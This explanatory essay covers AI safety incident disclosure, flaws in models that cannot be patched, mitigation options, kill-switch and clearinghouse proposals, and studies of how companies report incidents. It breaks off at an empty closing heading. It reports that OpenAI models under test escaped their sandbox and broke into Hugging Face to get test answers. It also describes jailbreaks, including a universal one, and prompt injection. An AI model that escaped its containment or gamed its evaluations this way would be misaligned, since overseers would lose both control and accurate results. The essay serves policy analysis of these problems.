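# Disclosing AI safety incidents and dealing with flaws that cannot be patched after release

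## What a flaw, an incident and a fix are in an AI system

Disclosing an AI safety problem means telling someone outside the developer about it, whether the public, a regulator, or the people it affects. Remediating it means removing the problem or reducing the harm it can do. In ordinary software, disclosure usually leads to remediation. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes a practice about thirty years old in which a researcher reports a security hole privately, the vendor gets time to repair it, and the public hears of it only afterward. The practice assumes that the vendor can repair the flaw and get the repair to the people who run the software.

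Either half of that assumption can be false for AI models. Hosted models run on servers the developer controls, so the developer can change or withdraw them. Open-weight models can be downloaded by anyone and run on their own computers, where the developer can do neither. Even when a developer knows exactly what goes wrong in a model, hosted or open-weight, it may have no complete way to stop it. More developers now regularly publish details of cyber threats involving AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts. Discussing whether publication leads to repairs first requires defining some terms.

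### Flaws, incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

The most usable definitions are in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the design for a common form on which outsiders can report problems to several AI developers at once. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone or something violate a written or implied policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazard and vulnerability share one definition, "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". Hazard is the term safety engineers use, and vulnerability is the term used in security.

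An imaginary airline's customer-service chatbot sometimes misstates the refund rules, which is a flaw. When a passenger believes the chatbot, cancels and loses the fare, that is an incident. The chatbot can also cancel bookings without asking for confirmation, so someone could lose a seat because of a clumsily worded message. A safety engineer would call that a hazard. If a stranger can get another passenger's itinerary by typing a certain sentence, a security engineer would call that a vulnerability.

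"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. The form asks early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. It uses the answers to direct the report to one of four tracks (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard), because different teams handle them.

Other definitions are narrower. Cattell and colleagues count as a flaw only unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. The CVE programme, the software industry's numbered catalogue of security holes, requires an exploitable weakness that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Racial bias in medical imaging, one of the examples in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), would normally fail the CVE test, even if it hurt many patients. Jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should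 refuse) are hard to call "unexpected", since every developer now expects them. The definition in *FLARE-AI* covers both this kind of bias and jailbreaks, but it also covers a great deal else.

Deciding what else counts as a flaw is difficult because people expect models to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. The vendor learns almost nothing from one missed e-mail, and even thousands may only require an addition to the training data. But a report of an easy way to get any message past the filter would point to a flaw. There are also some failures that a developer will not accept even once. Whether a bad output reveals a flaw is therefore often a statistical judgement, on which a vendor and a reporter can honestly disagree. A flaw may also concern more than one vendor. Ruth Appel, one of the researchers behind the framework, told Stanford HAI that flaws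 often recur in models with similar training data or architecture.

### Why a model has no line to correct

A software patch works because the defect is in a specific place in the code. *A Multi-Dataset Evaluation of Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) explains that in a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker run their own code. The usual fix is to check the length of the data before writing it. An engineer can identify the faulty line, rerun the attack to confirm that it fails, and send out the new version through an automatic updater. Most security patches change only a few lines, according to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of how openness affects the security of language models.

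A language model is a set of numbers, often many billions of them, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs look right. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour directly, and it can't be worked out by reading the weights. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but grants it in a language that was rare in its training data, the developer can't fix the flaw by deleting a line of code. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies showing this pattern.

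The developer can train the model further, either by fine-tuning it on examples of the desired behaviour or by "unlearning", which is training meant to remove a piece of knowledge. Zingg and colleagues consider both unreliable, and report that such training sometimes only makes the weakness harder to find. In their view, only retraining from scratch makes it certain that a vulnerability is gone, and that costs too much to do after every discovery. Even retraining would not guarantee safe outputs in general, because a generative model produces new text by design.

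Research on model editing aims for something closer to a true patch. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task formally. It starts with a model with parameters θ₀, a request that prompt x should now produce answer y*, and a set N of all the other behaviours that should stay the same. The goal is to find new parameters θ′, or a small add-on that leaves θ₀ alone, so that the request succeeds and N does not change. Keeping N unchanged is difficult because an edit can leak into prompts that merely share words with the edited one. The paper measures this leakage as the share of supposedly untouched prompts for which the new answer is among the model's top predictions.

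Fine-tuning may work better for editing models than its poor record suggests. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces that record to a bad procedure, in which researchers trained on each correction until the model learned it before moving to the next. Passing repeatedly over all the corrections in small batches, and choosing better which parameters to adjust, beat the leading editing methods by large margins. This result is encouraging for changes with a stated target, but an instruction such as "Refuse this kind of request, in whatever words or language it comes" is much harder to write as an input x and a target output y*.

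Fixes for ordinary software can also be incomplete or unavailable. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete fixes in three widely used Python packages, including one in PyYAML that later let attackers run code. Some flaws have no general repair. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic between the networks of the internet and is too entrenched to replace. The industry responds by patching known exploits, making attacks harder, and layering safeguards so that one failure does not let an attacker through. Such flaws are exceptional in software, but many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities also have no general repair.

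### Where a developer can intervene

A patch removes a defect that developers have located, while a mitigation makes a flaw harder to trigger or less harmful without removing it. Most of what developers do after release is mitigation, and much of it happens outside the model. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early catalogue of responses, from blocking individual users to destroying the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents (models that act through software tools), adds measures in the computer environment around the model. Together with changes to the model itself, the measures in these two papers give developers seven places to act.

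| Place | What the developer can do there | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Train a new model on different data or towards different goals | Slow and costly; existing copies stay as they were |
| Weights | Fine-tune or edit the model, or return to an earlier version (a rollback) | May hide the behaviour or disturb others |
| System instructions | Rewrite the standing text the model receives before each conversation | The model may not follow it; anyone running a copy can delete it |
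| Input and output filters | Stop suspicious requests or dangerous answers on the way through | Anyone running a copy can leave them out |
| Tool permissions | Take away web browsing, code execution or payments | Users lose the function |
| User access | Ban accounts, cap usage, admit only vetted customers, close the service | Works only where the developer controls access |
| Computer environment | Revoke credentials, block outgoing connections, restrict access to files | Limits what an agent can do, not what a model can tell a user |

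Only changes to training or weights alter the model itself, and even these may not remove the flaw. O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the capability behind them. Still, a mitigation can be enough. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers can build a secure system out of insecure components if they put the right controls around them.

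The field has little written guidance on how to choose among these measures under pressure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for tested playbooks for deciding when to freeze fine-tuning, cut off access or roll back a version, because existing incident procedures do not fit frontier AI. O'Brien and colleagues consider the restrictions in their own catalogue "largely unenforceable" for open models.

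### Four meanings of "cannot be patched"

People say that an AI flaw cannot be patched when they mean one of four rather different things.

Some flaws have no known complete fix. Sinha and colleagues cite adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers have studied these for over a decade and made little progress. A developer in this position can mitigate the flaw and keep looking for a fix. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) expect that defenders will end up buying add-on filters to compensate for insecure models.

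Sometimes a fix exists but cannot reach every copy. Zingg and colleagues observe that no established channel pushes updates to models people have downloaded. A copy may run offline, where its owner never hears of the update, or the owner may have fine-tuned it so that the update no longer fits. A fix can also miss copies inside a single organisation. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change their own memory and components, treats a rollback as partial unless cached material, inherited components and downstream agents pass the same tests as the part engineers rolled back.

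A flaw may also be called unpatchable because the fix would remove something users want. No hostile message could hijack an e-mail assistant that never acted on anything it read, but few people would want that assistant. The most extreme fix is to shut the model down. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues remark that few yet depended on either. Companies may hesitate longer once other firms' products depend on a model. Even a modest correction has a drawback, since, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes, it conflicts with the needs of users who want a model to stay the same, including researchers who want to reproduce a result. A flaw that "cannot" be patched in this sense is one whose fix would take away too much, and a regulator might judge that differently from a developer.

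Finally, the harm may already have happened. If an agent has wired money or published medical records, correcting the model can only prevent future harm. The people affected still need to be warned and compensated, and the damage repaired where possible.

A single flaw can be unpatchable in all of these ways. For example, an open-weight model that is good at chemistry might have a jailbreak. No known training stops every variant of it, and a partial fix would not reach most of the copies already downloaded. Removing the model's knowledge of chemistry would spoil it for students, and someone may already have used the jailbreak to get a dangerous recipe.

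### Effectiveness and reach

Effectiveness and reach help in judging any remedy. Effectiveness is the share of the harm a remedy prevents where somebody applies it, and reach is the share of the copies in use to which somebody applies it. Suppose the developer of an open-weight model releases a corrected version that prevents 90% of the harm a copy would otherwise do, and the owners of 40% of copies install it. The developer would probably announce the 90% figure, but if every copy does the same amount of harm, the remedy prevents 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, or 36% of the total.

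The weak point is the assumption that every copy does the same amount of harm. This is tolerable for most software, because the person who installs a patch is usually the person at risk, and each installation leaves one fewer target. Zingg and colleagues explain that jailbreaks are different because the victim of a weapon built with a model's help may never have used the model. The person who built the weapon wants the old copy and has no reason to update. The well-meaning users who do update were not going to hurt anyone, so their updates barely reduce the danger.

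The second term in the calculation should therefore be the share of the harm that would have come from the copies that get the fix, rather than the share of copies that get it. With the same invented figures, if the 40% of owners who update would have caused only 5% of the harm, the fix prevents 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%, of the harm. Persuading another 40% of owners who would have caused equally little harm to update would raise that to 9%.

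The gap is narrower when the owner of the copy is also the likely victim. If an agent might obey instructions hidden in a web page (a prompt injection) and empty its owner's bank account, the owner has the same reason to update as the owner of any computer. The developer of a hosted model can change the version it serves without users having to install anything, so the main thing left to find out is whether the fix works.

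## The main views on what should follow disclosure

People disagree about who should do what after a developer discloses a flaw or an incident. Much of the debate in 2026 concerns an event in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models escaped the closed test environment, or sandbox, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people store and share AI models, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public on 21 July. Two days later, members of Congress introduced two bills on advanced AI, according to Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

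Six broad views have come out of the debate. They overlap, and some of the people below hold more than one.

### Let companies report quickly and without fear

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, told Buie-Moltz that AI systems change too fast for the kind of oversight that suits mature technologies. Testing them can reveal risks that neither the developer nor a regulator expected. The developer's own staff are therefore often the first to learn of a new kind of failure, and if they keep quiet, nobody else can prepare for it. Laseter thinks policy should mainly aim to "maximize rapid disclosure, information sharing and collaborative remediation". He thinks the worst outcome is that companies hide vulnerabilities because they expect reporting them to lead to automatic punishment or an unwarranted shutdown.

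This is an argument against punishing companies for reporting, but a regulator could be lenient with companies that come forward and still be harsh with those that conceal. Chris Parker, a Darden colleague who draws a comparison with product recalls, wants roughly that combination. However, a threat to punish concealment only works if somebody outside the company has a decent chance of finding out.

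Kai Chen, who leads research at OpenAI on alignment (making models behave as people intend), defends voluntary disclosure on slightly different grounds. In September the company published six reports of its models misbehaving and a procedure for publishing more. Chen told Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that the industry has no shared standard for what to disclose, so OpenAI is acting voluntarily and hopes its reports will inform common standards and regulation. Chen also said that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*).

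Laseter worries that rules might harm voluntary reporting, while Chen treats it as a trial run for rules. OpenAI says its procedure favours publishing even when staff are unsure whether an incident matters. But the company still decides what the public hears, because an employee who wants to publish a case and is overruled can only appeal to senior leadership.

### Send reports to someone other than the developer

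Outsiders who find flaws complain instead that developers judge reports about their own models. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that the developer who receives a jailbreak report decides how serious the jailbreak is, how soon to fix it, and often whether the finder may ever talk about it.

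They think developers have reasons to make these decisions badly. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testers, so admitting a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. A written record of a known risk could also help someone who later sues for negligence, which makes it tempting not to answer at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) evidence of a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, including redacted instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

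Only OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly offer outsiders a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies require the researcher to sign a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. A universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and the agreements leave it unclear whether the finder is allowed to warn the other companies. A researcher who refuses to sign has no safe harbour, since looking for harmful outputs usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

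Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would do for AI what CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done for software since 1988. It would take reports year-round and grade them by a standard that all the leading developers helped write. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish, and it would release figures on how long each developer took. In the meantime, they ask developers to narrow their non-disclosure agreements and publish their grading rubrics.

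Barton-Cooper and Gleave's best evidence that developers can do better is Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly forced it to suspend access to its model Claude Fable 5 over cyber risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that how open a reporting channel is depends more on outside pressure than on the severity of the risk.

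Longpre and colleagues make a similar proposal without accusing developers of bad faith. They object that organisations don't pass on reports by default, so a person who finds a flaw in five companies' models has to contact all five. Of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, 8 coordinate with other organisations and only 3 accept anonymous reports. Their common form can also send a report to coordinators and public registries. This is more modest than the clearinghouse, because nobody behind the form grades the flaw or sets a deadline.

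Both proposals make most sense if developers can act on what they learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that once companies know of a jailbreak they "can usually implement a fix". Google disagrees, saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons inside its products instead of a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. This would mitigate the flaw rather than patch it, but a coordinator may not need to ask for more.

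### Give a government the power to stop a model

A coordinator can warn a developer but can't make it act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to address this. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown.

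The best argument for the bill is that the federal government has already stopped AI models, and did it clumsily. In June the Commerce Department decided that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak and issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals apart from Americans, so it cut off everyone, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes this as improvising with a trade instrument that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He wants Congress to write the procedure before the next emergency, with restriction as the first step and shutdown as the last resort. He adds that federal agencies can already order unsafe food, toys and cars off the market. Moran, in a statement from the Office of Rep.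 Ted Lieu, calls it stewardship to ensure that people can still control the technology they build.

Some in the industry are open to the idea. According to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that most leading labs can already switch their systems off and that lawmakers may eventually have to require this. He also asked whether a third party could check that the switch works. Such a check would be useful because a developer might otherwise not discover that its shutdown procedure fails until it needs it.

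People who accept the principle still disagree about the threshold. Under the bill described in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the government could step in after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by a system that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill would cover only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and whose operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A lawyer who spoke to TechTarget called the revenue figure "very, very high" and thought it should reassure businesses that merely use AI. But in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that many firms have built their work around these models, so a shutdown that came too readily, or without clear standards, could itself cause economic harm.

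The bill may also cover too few incidents and companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident has to happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. The sponsors cite the Hugging Face break-in as the reason for their bill, but the bill might not have applied to it, because the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The revenue test would also miss a new company with a dangerous first model, since the company would have earned nothing from the model the year before.

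Other critics oppose the power at any threshold. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier write that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and what would justify it. The British government has rejected a mandatory switch because it would not stop people from building or using dangerous systems elsewhere, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Kötelezővé tehetnék az AI-rendszerek vészleállítóját az Anthropic társalapítója szerint* (2026).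 The June order is some evidence that a government can get a model offline, but not that doing so prevented any harm.

### Apply the security standards that already exist

Lieu takes the Hugging Face incident as a sign that models will get harder to contain as they become more capable. Satya Thallam thinks the containment was simply bad. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026), he attributes the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. He suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime. He doesn't know whether the newest models are as dangerous as their developers claim, but he thinks the companies need to fix their test environments either way.

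Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, takes a similar view. The Indian Express reported that he called OpenAI's sandbox "very badly engineered". He also dislikes talk of models that escape or lie, because it draws attention away from the people who built and deployed them. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal by two writers who claim no expertise in AI, argues more generally that new risks usually look a lot like old ones, and that the measures needed are less novel than either alarmed or dismissive people think.

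If this is right, repair is much easier than it looks, because the defect is in the test network, not in the model. Engineers can find the open connection, close it and check that it stays closed. The model may still look for the answers, but it can no longer reach them. Reporting would then let one company learn from another's misconfigured network, as it does with other software.

The argument has limits, though. OpenAI's models got out through a vulnerability that nobody had known about, and no standard can require a company to patch a vulnerability before anyone has found it. A standard can require a second barrier, which might have been enough. Chen accepts about half of the criticism. He told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI lacked sufficient controls, but also that its models had improved faster than it expected. Better test environments also don't prevent a jailbreak that gets weapons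 advice from a chatbot already on sale, because the answer reaches the user through the chatbot's normal output.

### Don't rely on the companies' word

An incident-reporting regime depends on honest reports. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) doubt that a voluntary system will produce them. They say they have worked inside a leading AI lab and that they help AI whistleblowers. They argue that a company under voluntary self-policing shares what it wants and hides the rest, so the public cannot know what share of its incidents it has published.

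Their main example is OpenAI's record. The company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public. OpenAI said that its six September reports were not comprehensive and did not reflect the full severity of the cases its procedure covers.

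Koch and his co-authors add that the employees best placed to correct a company's account depend on the company for their jobs. At the end of September OpenAI signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later it dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, which tends to support the article's argument against taking a company's word.

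A more suspicious version of this view holds that disclosure serves the companies, because saying a model is too capable to contain also advertises it. McGraw considers the companies' warnings largely public relations, and Thallam heard a rumour on Capitol Hill that Anthropic's predictions about its Mythos model were marketing. Thallam doesn't endorse the rumour. He says an engineer can sincerely believe that a model is a threat even if the claim is also good publicity.

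The other charge is that the remedies favour large firms. AI Central, an unsigned newsletter and so a weak authority, makes the case most directly. It argues that leading labs can pay for audits, compliance staff and resident evaluators, while smaller rivals may struggle to. This would hold even if every disclosure were accurate and well meant. The newsletter's other argument, that open-weight developers have no central organisation in which to place an evaluator, is weaker because it is untrue of some of them, such as Moonshot AI, the company that makes the open-weight model Kimi K3.

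McGraw wants regulators to make companies reveal their models' architecture, training data and testing, but not to dictate what those companies build. He doesn't trust evaluators who work inside the companies, and compares them to cult members reporting on their own cult.

### Judge a model before release if nobody can recall it

All of these proposals assume that somebody can act after a flaw comes to light, which is often false for open-weight models. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu tells CNBC that his bill leaves these models out because people download them and change whatever they like, so the government can't work with the developer on a fix. He leaves open whether an alert system could include them later.

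Anyone who accepts that premise and thinks some models are dangerous enough to need an off switch has a strong reason to want the decision made before release. A developer who withholds a model's weights can still release them next month, but a mistaken release can cause harm for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that you would have to find all of it before you could shut it down.

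Lieu doesn't draw this conclusion. He says his bill would not slow companies down as they build models and would apply only once a finished model turned out to be dangerous. President Trump came closer to it in his executive order of 2 June, which he used to ask companies to let the government test their models' cyber capabilities up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the tests cover only one kind of danger. US officials are also debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

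Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thinks open release makes people safer. After the break-in he said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. Hugging Face had just used its open-source models to contain and reconstruct the attack. Delangue's business is hosting such models, so he is hardly neutral, but he has a point about access. A security team that runs its own copy of a model can't be cut off the way Anthropic's customers in Britain were by the June order, which came without warning when some of them may have been using the models for defence.

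Judging models before release has two further problems. First, a country that blocks a release at home does not stop a foreign lab from publishing something similar, which is the same objection the British government raised to kill switches. Second, if testing keeps exposing risks nobody anticipated, as Laseter remarks, whoever approves models will sometimes approve one with a serious flaw, and that approval cannot be reversed once the weights are openly released.

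### Where the views part

Five questions divide these people, and the evidence on each could change what it makes sense to do.

- Does disclosure lead to repair? If companies usually fix what they announce, Laseter is right to protect the announcements above almost everything else. If they often don't, somebody outside has to follow up.
- Do penalties suppress reports? Laseter expects that they would. But Koch's examples come from a company that was holding back under a voluntary system, so there may be less candour to lose than Laseter fears. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that fear of lawsuits already keeps companies from answering reports.
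- Can anyone repair the flaw? Thallam's remedy suits a badly built test environment. Google and its critics disagree about jailbreaks, and a fast reporting system is worth much less if Google is right.
- Can the repair reach every copy? The more of the harm comes from downloaded copies, the stronger the case for deciding before release.
- Would a power to order a recall add anything? Developers can already switch off the models they host, and the US government has already made one of them do it. A new power would matter most where a developer refuses to act, or where a milder order than a shutdown would be enough. It would add little for copies that nobody can find.

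## Whether disclosure leads to repair: the statistical evidence

Laseter's case for protecting companies that report problems is strongest if those companies usually repair what they report. Researchers have reviewed thousands of AI incidents to see how the companies involved responded, but they mostly counted acknowledgement, meaning that a company publicly admitted that something had gone wrong or could go wrong. Repair is harder to count because someone has to retest the system and find that the flaw is gone or does less harm. The best evidence of repair after publicity is narrow and comes from a 2018 test of facial-analysis software.

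### Official responses to recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. Its founders took the idea from aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish details that the whole industry can learn from. The database has no investigators. In 2023 its editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use), hoping that companies would supply the technical detail missing from news stories.

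*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the whole AI Incident Database as it stood in March 2025, with 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a tagged response. Even that figure overstates how often developers and deployers came forward, because only 5 of the 163 reports tagged as responses were official statements they had volunteered. The others were usually a spokesperson answering a journalist or a reaction from someone else.

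The official statements included Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay, a report on a security robot that hit a toddler in a shopping centre, and Google's admission that Gemini was producing inaccurate historical images. The companies promised to learn from what had happened, but according to Richards and colleagues, none explained what it had learned or would do differently. But Microsoft did take Tay offline, so a statement without these details doesn't prove that a company did nothing.

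Incidents in the database were less likely to have a response when it was obvious which company was responsible. A single organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the people responding were victims, parents, police and legislators. For example, after fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, the editors tagged 21 responses, which record a campaign for new laws, but no developer repaired anything.

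The kind of victim may matter too. When Microsoft harmed an organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month, but when its chatbot Tay harmed users, it responded with a blog post. Richards and colleagues call their evidence on this tentative, and a comparison of two incidents is weak evidence. They found seven incidents that drew a response where users were the victims and one organisation had both built and deployed the system. In three, legislators held the company to account, partly under existing trade and data laws. The other responses were mostly insubstantial, such as a statement or a temporarily disabled feature. Where other businesses had built products on a large company's language model, the researchers found no response from the large company.

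The 5% figure is not a rate for the industry, because the database depends on English-language news and a few very active contributors. A company that quietly fixed a flaw would also count as not having responded.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock markets have a legal reason to be more careful. Their public filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements.

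Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether companies reported specific incidents in these filings. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months. (Current reports announce important events that cannot wait for the next quarterly report.) Companies identified the incident itself in 4 cases (1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 3.3%). In 3 more, they reported a related lawsuit or investigation without properly describing the event. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the technology or the kind of harm, and for the other 22 they contained nothing related.

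The total of seven is an upper bound, because a second coder disagreed with the classification of all three lawsuit cases. It is unlikely to be much too low, because the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found nothing they had missed.

Two of the four identified incidents had cost the company a great deal. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment tied to the suspension and restructuring of Cruise, its self-driving car business. Both companies were reporting the cost of stopping or cutting back the activity. The remedy led to the disclosure, so treating a correlation between filings and remedies as evidence that disclosure leads to repair would get the causation backwards. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI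 led to a filing that identified the incident or a legal consequence of it.

Chincholikar and Chawla did not search company blogs, press releases or court records, so they may have counted a company as silent even though it had explained a failure there and fixed it. Seven cases are also too few to show whether companies report worse incidents more often.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample to ask a looser question. They checked whether a company had warned investors about the type of risk involved in an incident. To do this, they sorted both incidents and company filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. They pooled 9,001 incidents from three databases and collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event.

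| | Company had warned of this type of risk before the incident | Company had not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It did so, or reported the incident, by its next regular filing | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| It did neither | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not mention before or after the incident. Coverage depended heavily on the type of harm. Companies covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or was attacked, but only 2% of those that harmed society more broadly, for example through disinformation.

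An incident can count as covered even if the company never disclosed the particular flaw. In August 2018 Microsoft told investors that the datasets behind its AI "may be insufficient or contain biased information". That November a study reported that Microsoft's facial-recognition software read more negative emotions into the faces of Black basketball players than those of white players. The incident counts as covered, although investors would have learned nothing about emotion recognition from the filing. Microsoft left the passage unchanged in its next filing.

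This was typical. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents (1%) led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%). Allmendinger and colleagues also looked at 972 occasions on which a company began to warn about a new type of risk. Almost all came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% came within a year of that company's own incident of the same type. Companies seem to have started warning about AI because public attention to AI grew rather than because of their own incidents.

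The share of incidents whose type never appears in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This improvement is hard to interpret because companies may be warning about AI regardless of their exposure, as they did with cybersecurity. Cybersecurity warnings used to help predict which companies would suffer breaches, but the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began warning whatever their risk. A warning also doesn't reduce the risk by itself. Tesla has warned investors about failures of its driver-assistance features since 2016, and the databases kept recording crashes. That doesn't prove the warnings were useless, since the number of crashes also depends on how many people use the features.

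The study has several limits, and some make the companies look better than they should. Matching by type of risk is lenient. In a check of 94 covered incidents, almost half of the matching passages described the company's AI only in general terms. The databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. Language models did most of the coding, although they agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The sample also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, including Anthropic and OpenAI, even though OpenAI is involved in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

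Allmendinger and colleagues observed only what companies filed, which is the main limit on what their study can show about repair. They could not distinguish a company that fixed the flaw without changing its filing from one that did nothing. The low figures are therefore good evidence that companies rarely acknowledge incidents to investors, but they show almost nothing about how often companies fix the flaws.

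### A vendor's figures on unfixed flaws

*We know GenAI is risky, so why aren't we fixing its flaws?*, published by Help Net Security, reports findings from Cobalt, a security company that runs penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses). Cobalt says it finds serious vulnerabilities more often in applications built on language models than in any other type of system it tests, and that organisations fix those vulnerabilities least often.

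The disclosure here is private, because the tester tells the organisation that runs the application. If Cobalt is right, flaws often go unrepaired even when the people best placed to fix them have been told. But Cobalt sells these tests and benefits when companies worry about untested AI. The article gives no percentage for repairs, no sample size and no definition of a fix. The repair rate could also be low because the flaws are hard to fix, rather than because organisations neglect them. Prompt injection is among the most common findings, and an organisation can usually mitigate it but not remove it. According to the article, the flaws organisations fix quickly are probably the easy ones.

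### Cases where publicity was followed by change

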